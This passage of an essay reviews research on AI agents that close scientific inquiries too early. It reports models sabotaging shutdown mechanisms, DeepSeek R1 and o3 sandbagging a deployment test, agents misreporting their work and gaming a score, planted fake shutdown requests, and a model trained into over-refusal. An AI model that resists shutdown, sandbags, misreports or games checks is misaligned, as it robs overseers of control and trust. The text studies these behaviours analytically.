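Bi and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that had overstated in 97% of its answers. They first trained it to imitate 545 of the example investigations that GPT-6 Sol had written with access to the official report and verdict. After that, they used reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended almost entirely on whether the model was right to close the case or leave it open.

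| Investigator | Closed cases that should close | Left undetermined cases open | Balanced accuracy | Fall in closures when grounds were missing | Answers that overstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 81% | 19% | 49.9 | 6 points | 97% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after imitation | 45% | 93% | 69.2 | 26 points | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after reinforcement learning | 81% | 85% | 83.3 | 16 points | 38% |
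| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 59% | 79.3 | 7 points | 91% |
| Rule that reads only the source | 78% | 88% | 83.0 | None | Not applicable |

Imitation made the model more careful but not much better at finding causes. It named the right cause in 56% of cases, up from 54%, while the share of its causal claims that rested on evidence it had read rose from 26% to 78%. It also became too cautious and left more than half of the solvable cases open. When it did so, it named specific missing evidence only 32% of the time, whereas Gemini always did.

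The examples of undetermined cases were essential. Without them, the trained model never left a case open and overstated in 84% of its answers.

The model's record of hypotheses also seems to have mattered. It marks each explanation as open, favoured or weakened and cites the evidence for every change, much like the tables doctors fill in during structured reflection. Without the record, closures fell by only 9 points when the grounds were missing, instead of 26, although accuracy was no worse. Asking the untrained model to keep such a record did little, and 95% of its answers were still overstated. This part of the test had only 23 cases, so the record's effect could be due to chance, but it was clearer when the researchers included the server cases.

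Reinforcement learning raised balanced accuracy to 83.3, about the same as the 83.0 of the rule that reads only the source. But the model wasn't merely following that rule, because when accuracy was measured within each source and then averaged, the model scored 74.1 and the rule scored 50. Still, the model's decisions followed the evidence less closely than before training, and the share of its answers that addressed alternative explanations fell from 38% to 17%. Rewarding correct decisions apparently encouraged the model to rely more on clues other than the evidence.

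The 83.3 may also be slightly too high, because the researchers chose which version of the model to keep partly based on its results on 22 of the 64 test cases. On the other 42, the model scored 86.4, but the source-only rule scored 98.3, since nearly all the cases the rule gets wrong were among the 22. Those 42 cases therefore can't show whether the model learned more than the rule.

### When caution turns into refusal

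When Bi and colleagues added the AI judge's score for the quality of conclusions to the reward for correct decisions, the model almost stopped closing cases. After ten training steps, it closed only 17% of the cases it should have closed.

The likely reason is that this kind of reinforcement learning compares the model's attempts at a case with each other. The model makes eight attempts, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If all eight make the same wrong decision, they get the same reward for it, so that part of the reward has no effect on training. Their quality scores still differ, however. If all eight wrongly leave a solvable case open and the judge prefers the one with the most careful wording, training makes that wrong answer more likely.

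When this stage began, the model already left more than half of the solvable cases open, so it would often have produced groups like that. Bi and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but the collapse did not happen when they counted the quality score only for attempts with the right decision. Balanced accuracy then rose from 69.2 to 73.0. That was a much smaller gain than with the simple reward, but the model's decisions followed the evidence more closely.

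The judge's scores alone would not have revealed the collapse. The model that rarely closed a case overstated in just 19% of its answers and had the highest average quality score of any version the researchers trained. A model can easily avoid overstatement by refusing to conclude, so anyone measuring overstatement must also measure how often the model reaches conclusions that the evidence supports.

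Learning to abstain in one setting may not help in another. When Bi and colleagues tested Abstain-R1, a small model that other researchers had trained to abstain on single questions, 44% of its investigations ended without any decision. Bi and colleagues' own models had trouble with unfamiliar subjects. On 20 medical cases, the untrained model closed nearly every case, whether or not the record contained the finding that would confirm the diagnosis. After imitation training, the model left 92% of the unconfirmed cases open but closed only 25% of the confirmed ones. Training had made it more cautious but not clearly better at telling strong evidence from weak.

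## How do AI research agents settle scientific questions too early?

The models Bi and colleagues tested could only read a case file. A research agent also chooses the hypotheses, runs the experiments and decides when to write up, so it can stop considering alternatives at any of these points.

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for failures at every step. They built 100 tasks from published papers in seven scientific fields and withheld the papers' conclusions. Eight combinations of model and scaffold each attempted every task, for a total of 800 runs. An AI judge then checked each run's code, data, logs and report for 45 kinds of failure. The table shows some of the kinds closest to premature closure.

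| Step | Failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Chose a hypothesis that the planned test could not disprove | 45% |
| Literature search | Stopped searching too soon | 55% |
| Experiment | Planned an experiment that did not test the hypothesis | 53% |
| Analysis | Noted contrary evidence but ignored it in the conclusions | 61% |
| Self-review | Found a serious flaw but did not fix it | 83% |
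| Write-up | Exaggerated the findings and hid negative results | 78% |

These figures are rough. On 50 runs that human experts also labelled, the experts agreed with about 85% of the failures the judge reported, and the judge found about 81% of the failures the experts did. But the researchers had used the same 50 runs to refine their categories, so agreement may be lower on other runs. They also have less confidence in the self-review category than in most others. The judge found an average of 16 kinds of failure per run, but the researchers did not report how many it would find in the work of human scientists, so the study can't show whether agents are worse than people.

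### Choosing and dropping hypotheses

Some of these agents settled the question before running an experiment. One set out to show that research combining three technologies was an emerging field rather than an established one. It would abandon this hypothesis only if more than half of the papers in its collection combined all three and formed a mature field. The actual share was about 0.67%, so the hypothesis had no real chance of being rejected.

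Another agent had to estimate a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly an event happens in different groups. The agent simulated patients and recorded whether each had heart disease, but not when the disease developed, so no analysis of the data could have produced a hazard ratio.

The two agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied began with hypotheses that the researchers who wrote the original papers found reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. Each agent first tested its most ambitious idea on a small set of hand-picked or artificial data, then dropped it when the results were disappointing. Both had given up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. The agent designing a detector rejected all six of its approaches in the first 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left.

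Suppose a small dataset has a 30% chance of revealing a real effect. An agent that drops each idea after one negative result will discard 70% of the ideas that would have worked, and if it starts with its best ideas, it will lose those first. David Africa, who co-wrote the other paper, found that the ideas from that paper's agent became "narrower and less interesting" each time it gave one up.

The agents could have afforded larger tests, since one used just over a third of its budget for model use and the other about 40%. Stopping is hard to defend under decision theory when another test would cost little and could change the direction of the project.

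Kirgis and colleagues had seen agents rush in pilot runs, so they told later agents to explore for 48 hours before writing anything. But a subagent could waive this rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. Croskerry's forcing strategies for doctors have the same weakness, because they depend on the doctor they are meant to restrain.

### Reading the results

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) examined how agents respond to evidence by running three models more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as simulating a material. Others required the agent to infer something hidden, such as the structure of an unknown molecule or the metals dissolved in a solution. The best agents scored almost perfectly on the simpler procedural tasks, but none reached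 60% on the broadest versions of the molecule and solution tasks.

To study the agents' reasoning, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn 626 of the runs into diagrams. Claude labelled each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement and commitment to an answer, then linked them, for example by connecting a test to the evidence it produced or evidence to a hypothesis it contradicted. The researchers then searched the diagrams for set patterns. For example, they counted evidence as ignored if it had no link to any later reasoning.

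Agents ignored evidence in 68% of these runs and never updated their beliefs in 71%. In 26% of the runs, they revised a hypothesis because evidence had refuted it.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed that an unknown molecule was an isopropyl ester and simulated the spectrum it should produce. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had a signal from three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but submitted that structure as its final answer, explaining that simulations can have errors. A simulation might well put a signal in slightly the wrong place, but the number of hydrogen atoms follows from the proposed structure.

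A run counted toward the 68% if it left even one piece of evidence unused, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds.

| Share of runs in which the agent... | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left some evidence unused | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Never revised a hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revised a hypothesis after a refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
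| Committed to a hypothesis without testing it | 5% | 10% | 11% |

Unused evidence is a poor measure of premature closure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 left evidence unused most often, probably because it used more tools and so collected more evidence, yet it performed best on the tasks and revised its hypotheses most often. Agents also left evidence unused more often on procedural tasks (82%) than on tasks that required inference (60%).

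The 71% is also hard to interpret, because an agent that never changed its mind may have been right the first time. The last two rows of the table are closer to premature closure, and their rates are much lower. An unresolved contradiction, like the one in the isopropyl case, is the clearest sign, because the agent had a specific reason to reconsider and did not.

The coding method may also have inflated some of the figures. Ríos-García and colleagues told Claude to leave out any link it was unsure about. Evidence was counted as ignored, and hypotheses as untested, when links were missing, so this instruction would have raised both counts. Human experts agreed with 95.7% of Claude's labels on a sample of 25 runs, but they seem to have checked only the labels Claude had made, which would not reveal the links it had missed. Claude also coded its own runs, along with those of the other two models.

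The models were already old when the paper appeared in April 2026. The version of GPT-4o dated from August 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. Each agent could call its model only 20 to 40 times per task, which may have led to fewer follow-up tests.

A further experiment suggests that agents need more than a good start on some tasks. The researchers gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run and let them continue. On procedural tasks, one or two steps were enough to improve the results. When agents had to identify molecules, analyse solutions or plan chemical syntheses, they improved only if they received nearly the whole run.

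### Checking the work

An agent that has misread a result can still catch the mistake when it checks its work. *Into the Unknown* tested agents on 15 open problems, mostly from scientists with ties to US national laboratories. Each scientist proposed a follow-up to one of their own papers and said what it would have to establish to succeed. The agents had no time limit. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it and had it assess its own work. They did this up to five times, or until the agent judged the work complete.

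The researchers then read the records of 64 runs. In 58 of them, the agent checked its work too leniently, for instance by treating a narrow check as proof that it had met a broader requirement. In 34, it recognised that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution. In 21, it cut down the task without permission.

Claude Fable 5 made a mistake of the first kind. It planned to test four families of mathematical functions at each of two settings, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments left out all four at one setting. It then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished, using the launcher's list instead of the original plan. The checker reported 41 out of 41 experiments complete, and the agent relied on it in later reviews. A check built from an incomplete list can't reveal what the list is missing, which was also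 the problem with the pruned fault trees.

Running for longer did not seem to help, since the same agent's longer runs scored no better than its shorter ones. This resembles the finding that doctors told to slow down spend more time but are no more accurate.

Sometimes an agent's check finds a problem and the agent doesn't fix it. In one run that Fei and colleagues describe, an agent compared a simple model for forecasting the energy used in heating and cooling with a neural network, and found that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network explained less than 8% of the variation in the data, so it had hardly learned anything. The agent noticed this in its self-review and called its main finding "uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or added a simple baseline, but it did neither, and it left the 22.4% figure in the opening of the abstract.

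The alerts about possible cancers failed in a similar way when no doctor acted on them. An agent can find a flaw during self-review and still submit the report without resolving it, unless the scaffold prevents this.

### Responding to criticism

The agents in Kirgis's study also received plenty of criticism before they finished. A subagent that could see only the draft paper never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of review, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats rather than designing a better experiment or trying a different approach. Both agents also gave too much weight to one outside AI reviewer that was more lenient than the others.

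A caveat is the right response to thin evidence when nobody can get more. These agents could have gathered more, so they closed the inquiry too early even where they did not overstate their findings. Africa complained that the paper he reviewed was "dense and heavily hedged".

The original authors scored the finished papers on a scale from 1 to 6. Africa's team gave theirs a 2 (reject), and the detector paper got a 1 (strong reject). Both sets of reviewers criticised the choice of data and experiments and said the conclusions did not follow.

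The agents revised individual conclusions, but neither reconsidered its whole approach after the first ten hours. One tested a rival method with the same training budget and overturned its main claim. The other got a result that seemed to reverse its main finding, checked the statistics and found an error.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. That agent also ran experiments that were too small, contributed nothing new and reported a negative result. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and began to scale up a candidate solution only when little money was left. This run is weaker evidence of premature closure because the agent ran out of money rather than giving up on the alternatives early. It also improved on the earlier agents by finding a dataset with a real change in the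 data instead of an artificial one.

Two research questions are too few to show how often agents behave this way. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been harsher than a neutral reader. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed to answer the question, which may have led them to present negative results as findings. Software faults reset the detector agent's session 14 times and the other agent's five times, erasing some of the agent's working memory each time. The researchers doubt that the resets mattered, since the two papers were about equally poor.

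The researchers also disagree about the cause. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two of them report that some colleagues blame a lack of creativity and others blame "epistemic lock-in", an inability to use feedback. Only lock-in is really premature closure, because an agent that lacks creativity may be willing to consider an alternative but unable to think of one, like the medical students who did better with a list of diagnoses in front of them. The two researchers also acknowledge that they are known for their views on whether AI will soon automate its own development, and that this could have influenced the study.

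### Completing the evidence for a claim

Researchers can ask whether an agent had enough evidence when it stopped, rather than why it stopped. Mao, Dai and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure*, using 50 physics problems based on published studies. They use "closure" to mean success, so an investigation reaches complete closure when its evidence fully supports an answer.

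Each of seven models attempted every problem three times. Every attempt received a score out of ten for the parts of the work it got right, and a separate rating for whether the investigation as a whole had answered the question. Claude Opus 5 did best, fully supporting its answer in 32.7% of attempts. It did so at least once on half the problems, but all three times on only 18%.

Of the 229 attempts that scored at least eight out of ten, 83 (36%) still lacked something the answer needed. Nearly all of these set up the calculations properly and produced the right outputs. The 83 attempts failed 16% of the criteria for identifying important features in the results and 21% of those for explaining them, while fully supported attempts failed only 2% and 3%, respectively. Some difference was inevitable, because an attempt that missed an essential criterion could not count as fully supported, but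 otherwise strong work tended to fall short at these two steps.

In one problem, the models had to work out how an electron's direction changes after a laser pulse frees it from an atom, and how this depends on the laser's strength. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced relevant results but described some curves as steadily falling when they rose or reversed direction. GPT-5.6 Sol interpreted its curves correctly and explained them. But its calculations suggested that its simplified model might not apply to strong lasers, and it did not resolve this. Kimi K3 found that the signs of its angles were inconsistent, corrected them, and justified the limits of its conclusion.

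Across all 1,050 attempts, agents met 87% of the applicable criteria for justifying the scope of their conclusions, but only 60% of those for carrying out required checks. This suggests that agents are better at qualifying a claim than at testing it, which fits what Kirgis and colleagues saw.

An agent can leave an investigation incomplete without closing it prematurely. Some agents may have run out of time, and an agent that openly said it had not found the mechanism would also have left its investigation incomplete. The grading is also uncertain, because GPT-5.6 Sol graded every attempt, including its own, and physicists who reviewed a selection of its judgements agreed with 76% of those that affected the closure rating. Mao and colleagues therefore provide better evidence that agents' answers often lack support than that the agents are wrongly confident in them.

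### Newer models

The newest models in any of these studies are GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both tested in *Into the Unknown*. An AI judge compared every submission with its code and logs to see whether the model had reported its work honestly, and also checked whether the submission met the scientist's requirements. The table compares the two models with earlier ones from the same companies. Each model submitted 15 papers.

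| Model | Passed every integrity check | Reported numbers that contradicted its records | Claimed work it had not done | Gave inadequate analysis or explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 14 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

The newer models misreport their work much less often, but their analysis has improved only a little. None of the 135 papers from the nine agents met every requirement, though a single missing log file was enough for a paper to fail. GPT-6 Astra met about 84% of the scientists' individual requirements.

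GPT-6 Astra also judged the papers, so it may have favoured its own. The scientists read some of the papers themselves and agreed with the judge every time about whether a paper had achieved its goal. But those papers came from Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so this does not show that GPT-6 Astra judged its own papers fairly.

It is also unclear whether the newer models check their work more strictly. The researchers say that the 64 runs they read came from 105 submissions by all nine agents, but nine agents would have produced 135 submissions, and seven would have produced 105. The sample may therefore not include the two newest models.

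### Why mathematics is different

In 2026 AI systems also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which is evidence against the idea that they give up on good ideas within hours. In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient computation that had been open since the late 1970s, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

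These results all came with versions that a proof checker could verify. A proof checker, such as Lean, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. Thousands of agents may each become convinced of a faulty argument, but the checker rejects those arguments however confident the agents are, so the question stays open and the search can go on.

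This suggests that lack of ability doesn't fully explain premature closure in research agents. Models can contribute to long and difficult searches when an external checker reliably identifies failed attempts. But success with a checker doesn't show that a model would recognise its own mistakes without one, and in most empirical research no program can check whether an explanation is right.

A valid proof also rules out every way the theorem could be false, including ways nobody has thought of, so it leaves no catch-all hypothesis to consider. An experiment can only favour some of the explanations being considered over others, and the true one may not be among them.

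Even in mathematics, people have to judge whether a theorem answers the question they care about. The September proof dealt with a fluid under a smooth outside force. The checker could verify that proof but not determine how much it left unsettled. The case with no outside force stayed open until 20 November, when Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof, which Terence Tao discussed in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*.

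In empirical work, the closest thing to a proof checker is an automatic score, such as accuracy on a held-out test. Kirgis and colleagues note that agents have beaten human experts at some tasks with a clear score, such as speeding up the training of small language models. *AI as Normal Technology* predicts rapid progress on such tasks.

But an agent can more easily get a high score for the wrong reason. In one task in Fei's study, an agent had to learn from examples how to solve a type of equation. The agent found the exact solution to one equation in the task's instructions and submitted that formula without reading the training data. Its error was close to zero, although it had learned nothing from the examples. Even when an agent gets a high score legitimately, the score shows only that the method works, and the agent may still give an untested explanation of why.

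## How does a successful result acquire an explanation nobody tested?

To establish why a method works, a researcher needs an intervention that changes only the proposed cause, evidence against rival explanations, and a correct prediction about a setting not used to form the explanation.

The agent in Eulig's particle-detector experiment did not test its claim about an early burst of light. It could have simulated events with equal numbers of photons but different bursts to check whether the number of photons was responsible instead. It could also have predicted how well the method would work at a greater distance.

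A fluent write-up can hide each gap. Suppose a paper reports that "adding a memory module improved accuracy by helping the agent keep track of its goals". The researchers added the module but did not manipulate goal-tracking itself, and the module may have helped by giving the agent more time to compute. Researchers can also truthfully call a result "consistent with our hypothesis" when every rival hypothesis predicts the same result. An explanation of a result in a new setting reads the same whether the researchers wrote it before or after seeing the result.

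Some of the research agents that Ríos-García and colleagues studied committed to hypotheses without testing them, but people also disagree about how much an experiment explains. A dispute that began in 2025 over AI models that resisted shutdown is a good example because both sides ran experiments and published their prompts.

### Why did models resist shutdown?

In *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research gave language models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message that its computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs, usually so that it could finish the problems.

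Some models prevented shutdown even after the researchers told them to "allow yourself to be shut down". OpenAI's codex-mini did so in 47% of runs when the instruction also included "even if you have not completed the task".

There are at least three possible explanations. The models might have a survival drive. They might be unsure whether to obey the instruction to solve the problems or the one to allow shutdown. Or reinforcement learning on problem-solving might have taught them to prioritize finishing a task over following instructions.

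Schlatter and colleagues tested the first explanation by warning the models that after a shutdown "you will never run again". Resistance rose substantially in every model they tested. But they thought the models had probably recognised the scenario as fictional, and said they could not be certain why the models resisted.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* then examined the second explanation. The company's interpretability team built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version of it.

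| What the researchers told the model | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the message arrived | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and you must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and you will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Shut down, but only after submitting your answers | 100% |

The researchers counted Gemini as complying in the 7% of runs where it immediately requested the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. They counted anything else as non-compliance, including trying to save its answers or look through the files, so the other 93% of runs were not necessarily sabotage. Palisade, by contrast, counted only successful sabotage.

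Gemini's written reasoning suggested that it was trying to finish its task. In 89% of the runs where it failed to comply despite an advance warning, its reasoning also included the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle.

The threat to wipe the model was the test that could distinguish a survival drive from ambiguity as the cause of resistance. If the cause is a strong survival drive, the threat should bring resistance back, but if it is ambiguity, the threat should make no difference once the priorities are clear. Gemini never resisted, and neither did o3 or o4-mini in 500 runs. Zero cases in 1,000 runs puts the true rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, though only for that prompt and environment.

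The test could not rule out a weak survival drive, because clear instructions might suppress one. Google DeepMind accepts this and argues that the environment is too sensitive to wording to measure a mild preference.

### The missing explanation

Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's executive director, replied that DeepMind hadn't tested the explanation his team thought most likely, a drive to complete tasks. In *All Compute Is Food*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he agreed that the models probably weren't afraid of dying, but said that DeepMind had compared only two explanations, a drive to survive and confusion.

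DeepMind's researchers said that Gemini was trying to complete its task, but they attributed this to unclear instructions rather than to a drive that might persist when the instructions were clear. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Change to the experiment | Strong survival drive | Ambiguous instructions | Task-completion drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say clearly that shutdown has priority | Resistance continues | Resistance ends | Resistance falls but may not end |
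| Also threaten to wipe the model | Resistance rises | No change | No change |
| Ask for shutdown after the task is done | Resistance continues | Resistance ends | Resistance ends |

DeepMind's results in the last two rows count against a strong survival drive, but ambiguous instructions and a task-completion drive predict the same result in each of those rows. Only the first row can distinguish these two explanations, and only if some resistance remains when the instructions are as clear as possible.

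*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that in Palisade's later study of 13 models, the three most capable (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction in the user's message to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction" lowered its rate to 2%.

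Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports a very different result for Grok 4, whose resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter instructions. The instruction's position may explain the difference. In July, Schlatter and colleagues had found that models resisted more often when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers set a model's general rules, than when it was in the user's message.

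DeepMind's researchers found that Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than their own. Ladish says that Palisade tried DeepMind's exact prompts and that some models still resisted some of the time, but he gave no figures. The only published check is a small one, BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, in which a participant in a one-week research project ran o4-mini in Palisade's environment. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt and in none of 100 with prompts modelled on DeepMind's. Ladish could still be right, because zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and he may have been talking about other models.

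Changing the instructions changed the behaviour, so unclear instructions are part of the cause. But ambiguity alone doesn't explain why o3 usually resolved the conflict by sabotaging the shutdown, since a merely confused model might just as well have stopped. A trained preference for finishing tasks would explain that tendency, so the two explanations complement each other. Live Science reports that Palisade called the task-completion account "the most likely explanation" and said that it needed further work.

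The answer matters because each explanation calls for a different remedy. Developers can fix ambiguity by writing better prompts, but fixing a task-completion drive would require changes to training. One commenter on the DeepMind analysis argued that the models may already treat shutdown as an obstacle to their goals but give more weight to explicit instructions for now. In that case, better prompts would prevent only the bad behaviours that somebody had thought to forbid.

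### A provisional finding hardens

DeepMind's researchers wrote that they were "not ruling out self-preservation as a motivating factor". Eight months later, Gerson and Aditya described the same behaviour as "an artifact of unclear instructions, not self-preservation" in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*. Two people who worked on the original analysis had advised them. They listed a learned tendency to complete tasks among the possible causes, but cited no new experiment that ruled it out. In much the same way, the diagnosis of vasculitis came to be stated more firmly as it passed through the patient's chart.

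Gerson and Aditya also investigated sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. They told the model DeepSeek R1 that it was taking a test for deployment and gave it a file saying that developers would not release a model that scored above 50% in arithmetic and would make it unlearn some of its abilities. R1 could score nearly 100%, but it scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. Its reasoning suggested that it thought the user wanted a low score.

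When the researchers rewrote the instructions to clarify the user's wishes, the rate fell to 4.2%. The same changes cut o3's rate from 31.6% to zero, and the researchers concluded that ambiguity "fully explained" the behaviour in both models.

But the rewriting changed more than the clarity of the user's wishes. One version labelled the section on consequences as one for models to ignore. The other moved the consequences to a list of past changes, with a note that models should not see them during testing. Even a model that was sandbagging in order to be released might have taken either change as a hint to disregard the consequences, and would then have sandbagged less.

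*Why did my model do that?*, a companion guide to such investigations, calls this kind of prompt change its most effective way of verifying a hypothesis, but also asks, "how can you determine what your counterfactual actually changes?" The same question applies to the threat to wipe the model. DeepMind's researchers added the threat to raise the stakes, but Thorstad treats it as giving the model a reason for the shutdown, which could make compliance more likely.

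### Doubts about who is asking

Newer models can also have a reason to resist shutdown that neither side had tested. An agent that reads web pages and files may come across a fake instruction to stop, so it has to judge whether a request is genuine. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and gave seven models a way to verify the sender's digital signature.

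Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply with 0.8% to 3.6% of requests, depending on the type of work. The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests with no means of verification. On one set of command-line tasks, Claude Fable 5's non-compliance rate rose from 0% with verification to 23% without it, and Qwen 3.8 27B's rose from 11.7% to 47.5%.

Some of that resistance was probably sensible caution. When the researchers planted fake requests in the data that agents were reading, Fable 5 obeyed one of 32. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had looked much more compliant than Fable 5 in the tests without verification, obeyed 26.

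Doubt about the sender can't be the whole explanation, because some models verified a request and still carried on without complying. In recordings of real software developers' sessions, 61% of the failures to comply came after the model had verified the request. The most common stated reason, given in 26% of all failures in those sessions, was that the task came first. That fits a task-completion drive, but Biyani and colleagues warn that a model's stated reasons do not establish its motives.

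### Looking inside the model

Palisade Research says in a fundraising appeal, *Help keep AI under human control*, that behavioural experiments mostly prove that a model can do something and reveal less about why. It wants to study models' internal workings as well. This is a good idea, but researchers who can see every part of a network may still find several explanations that fit its behaviour.

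A tiny network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 could work in either of two ways. It might check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then output 1 if the first condition holds and the second doesn't. Or it might check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then output 1 if either condition holds. Both procedures give the same output for all four possible pairs of inputs, so testing the outputs can't show which one the network uses.

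Statisticians call an explanation identifiable if the data and the assumptions single it out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) asked whether standard interpretability methods single out one explanation. They trained small networks on logical functions like the one above, which let them list every candidate explanation instead of stopping at the first that worked.

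One of these methods is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then work out what it computes. Méloux and colleagues found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. The other method is to start with a possible algorithm, find the parts of the network that seem to carry it out, and intervene on those parts to check whether the effects match the algorithm. Several algorithms passed this test, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

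Intervening is therefore not enough to tell which explanation is right if rival explanations predict the same result. Nobody can list all the candidate explanations for a large model's behavior, so a researcher who finds one convincing circuit usually doesn't know how many others would have been equally convincing. Results from the small networks can't establish how common this problem is in large ones.

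Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not have to be unique if it lets people predict and control what a model does. That is reasonable for many purposes, but two explanations that give the same predictions for every case so far can still differ on a new one, and developers most need to predict how a model will behave in untested situations.

Large models have also proved hard to explain completely. Jack Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team was moving away from seeking complete explanations and towards safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. Lindsey reports better progress with tools that turn a model's internal activity into readable text. Anthropic already uses these tools for some of its monitoring, but does not consider them reliable enough to be its main safeguard.

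### From analysis to interpretation

AI systems that do science also seem to be less reliable at interpreting results than at producing them. Kosmos is a research system that reads papers and analyses data for hours before writing a report. In *Kosmos* (2025), Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues had scientists check 102 statements from its reports.

| Type of statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% |
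| Claim about the published literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines findings | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

Someone who knew only that Kosmos was right about four times in five overall would trust its interpretations too much. The 57.9% accuracy figure for interpretations is imprecise because they were the smallest group, and experts who would agree about a calculation may disagree about whether an interpretation is accurate. But readers are likely to remember the interpretations, and a report may present them in the same style as the better-supported statements around them.

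An interpretation should always be tested against at least the null hypothesis that the proposed cause makes no difference. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, examined how often language models suggest null hypotheses. They gave 26 models the research question and background from recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, hid the scientists' hypotheses, and asked the models to propose their own. Scientists seldom proposed null hypotheses, and every model, including two systems that could search the web, did so even less often.

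Bao and colleagues tested what models propose when they start from a question. They did not give the models a scientist's hypothesis and contrary evidence, so the study does not show whether AI tends to keep hypotheses that the evidence contradicts. A model might rarely suggest that a drug has no effect and still accept that conclusion when the data support it. But if nobody asks it to consider the null hypothesis, it may not plan the experiment that would produce those data.

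In the same study, Bao and colleagues searched the abstracts of nearly 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025 for claims of no effect. The share of abstracts without such claims had been falling, but it rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It rose more in medicine, where AI is more widely used, than in social science. The researchers attribute the rise to language models, an explanation that needs more testing. The timing fits, but other things also changed after 2022, such as the amount of research on the pandemic. Comparing similar papers written with and without AI would be a better test.

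### Explaining a measurement that means something else

Sometimes a research agent explains a difference that isn't real. Suppose one paper reports that nerve cells reabsorb a chemical messenger in about 1 millisecond, and another reports about 10. An agent could repeat both experiments and get the same two numbers. It might then argue persuasively that both results can be true because the speed depends on the type of cell or how often it fires.

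But the first experiment may have timed how long the messenger took to leave the gap between the cells, on the unstated assumption that whatever left had been reabsorbed. If the messenger can drift out of the gap before cells take it up, the two papers measured different things and don't contradict each other. Repeating the experiments can't reveal this, because both numbers are reproducible. Somebody has to ask what each experiment measured, and then track where the messenger goes.

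The agent's account would be especially hard to dislodge because it explains all the data. But almost any explanation can be made to fit by adding a condition for each result that contradicts it, so the fit is weak evidence. A prediction about a cell type that nobody has measured would be a better test.

### Mechanisms as guides to the next experiment

Researchers should still propose mechanisms, because an experiment can be changed in countless ways and a guess about the cause helps them decide which change to try first.

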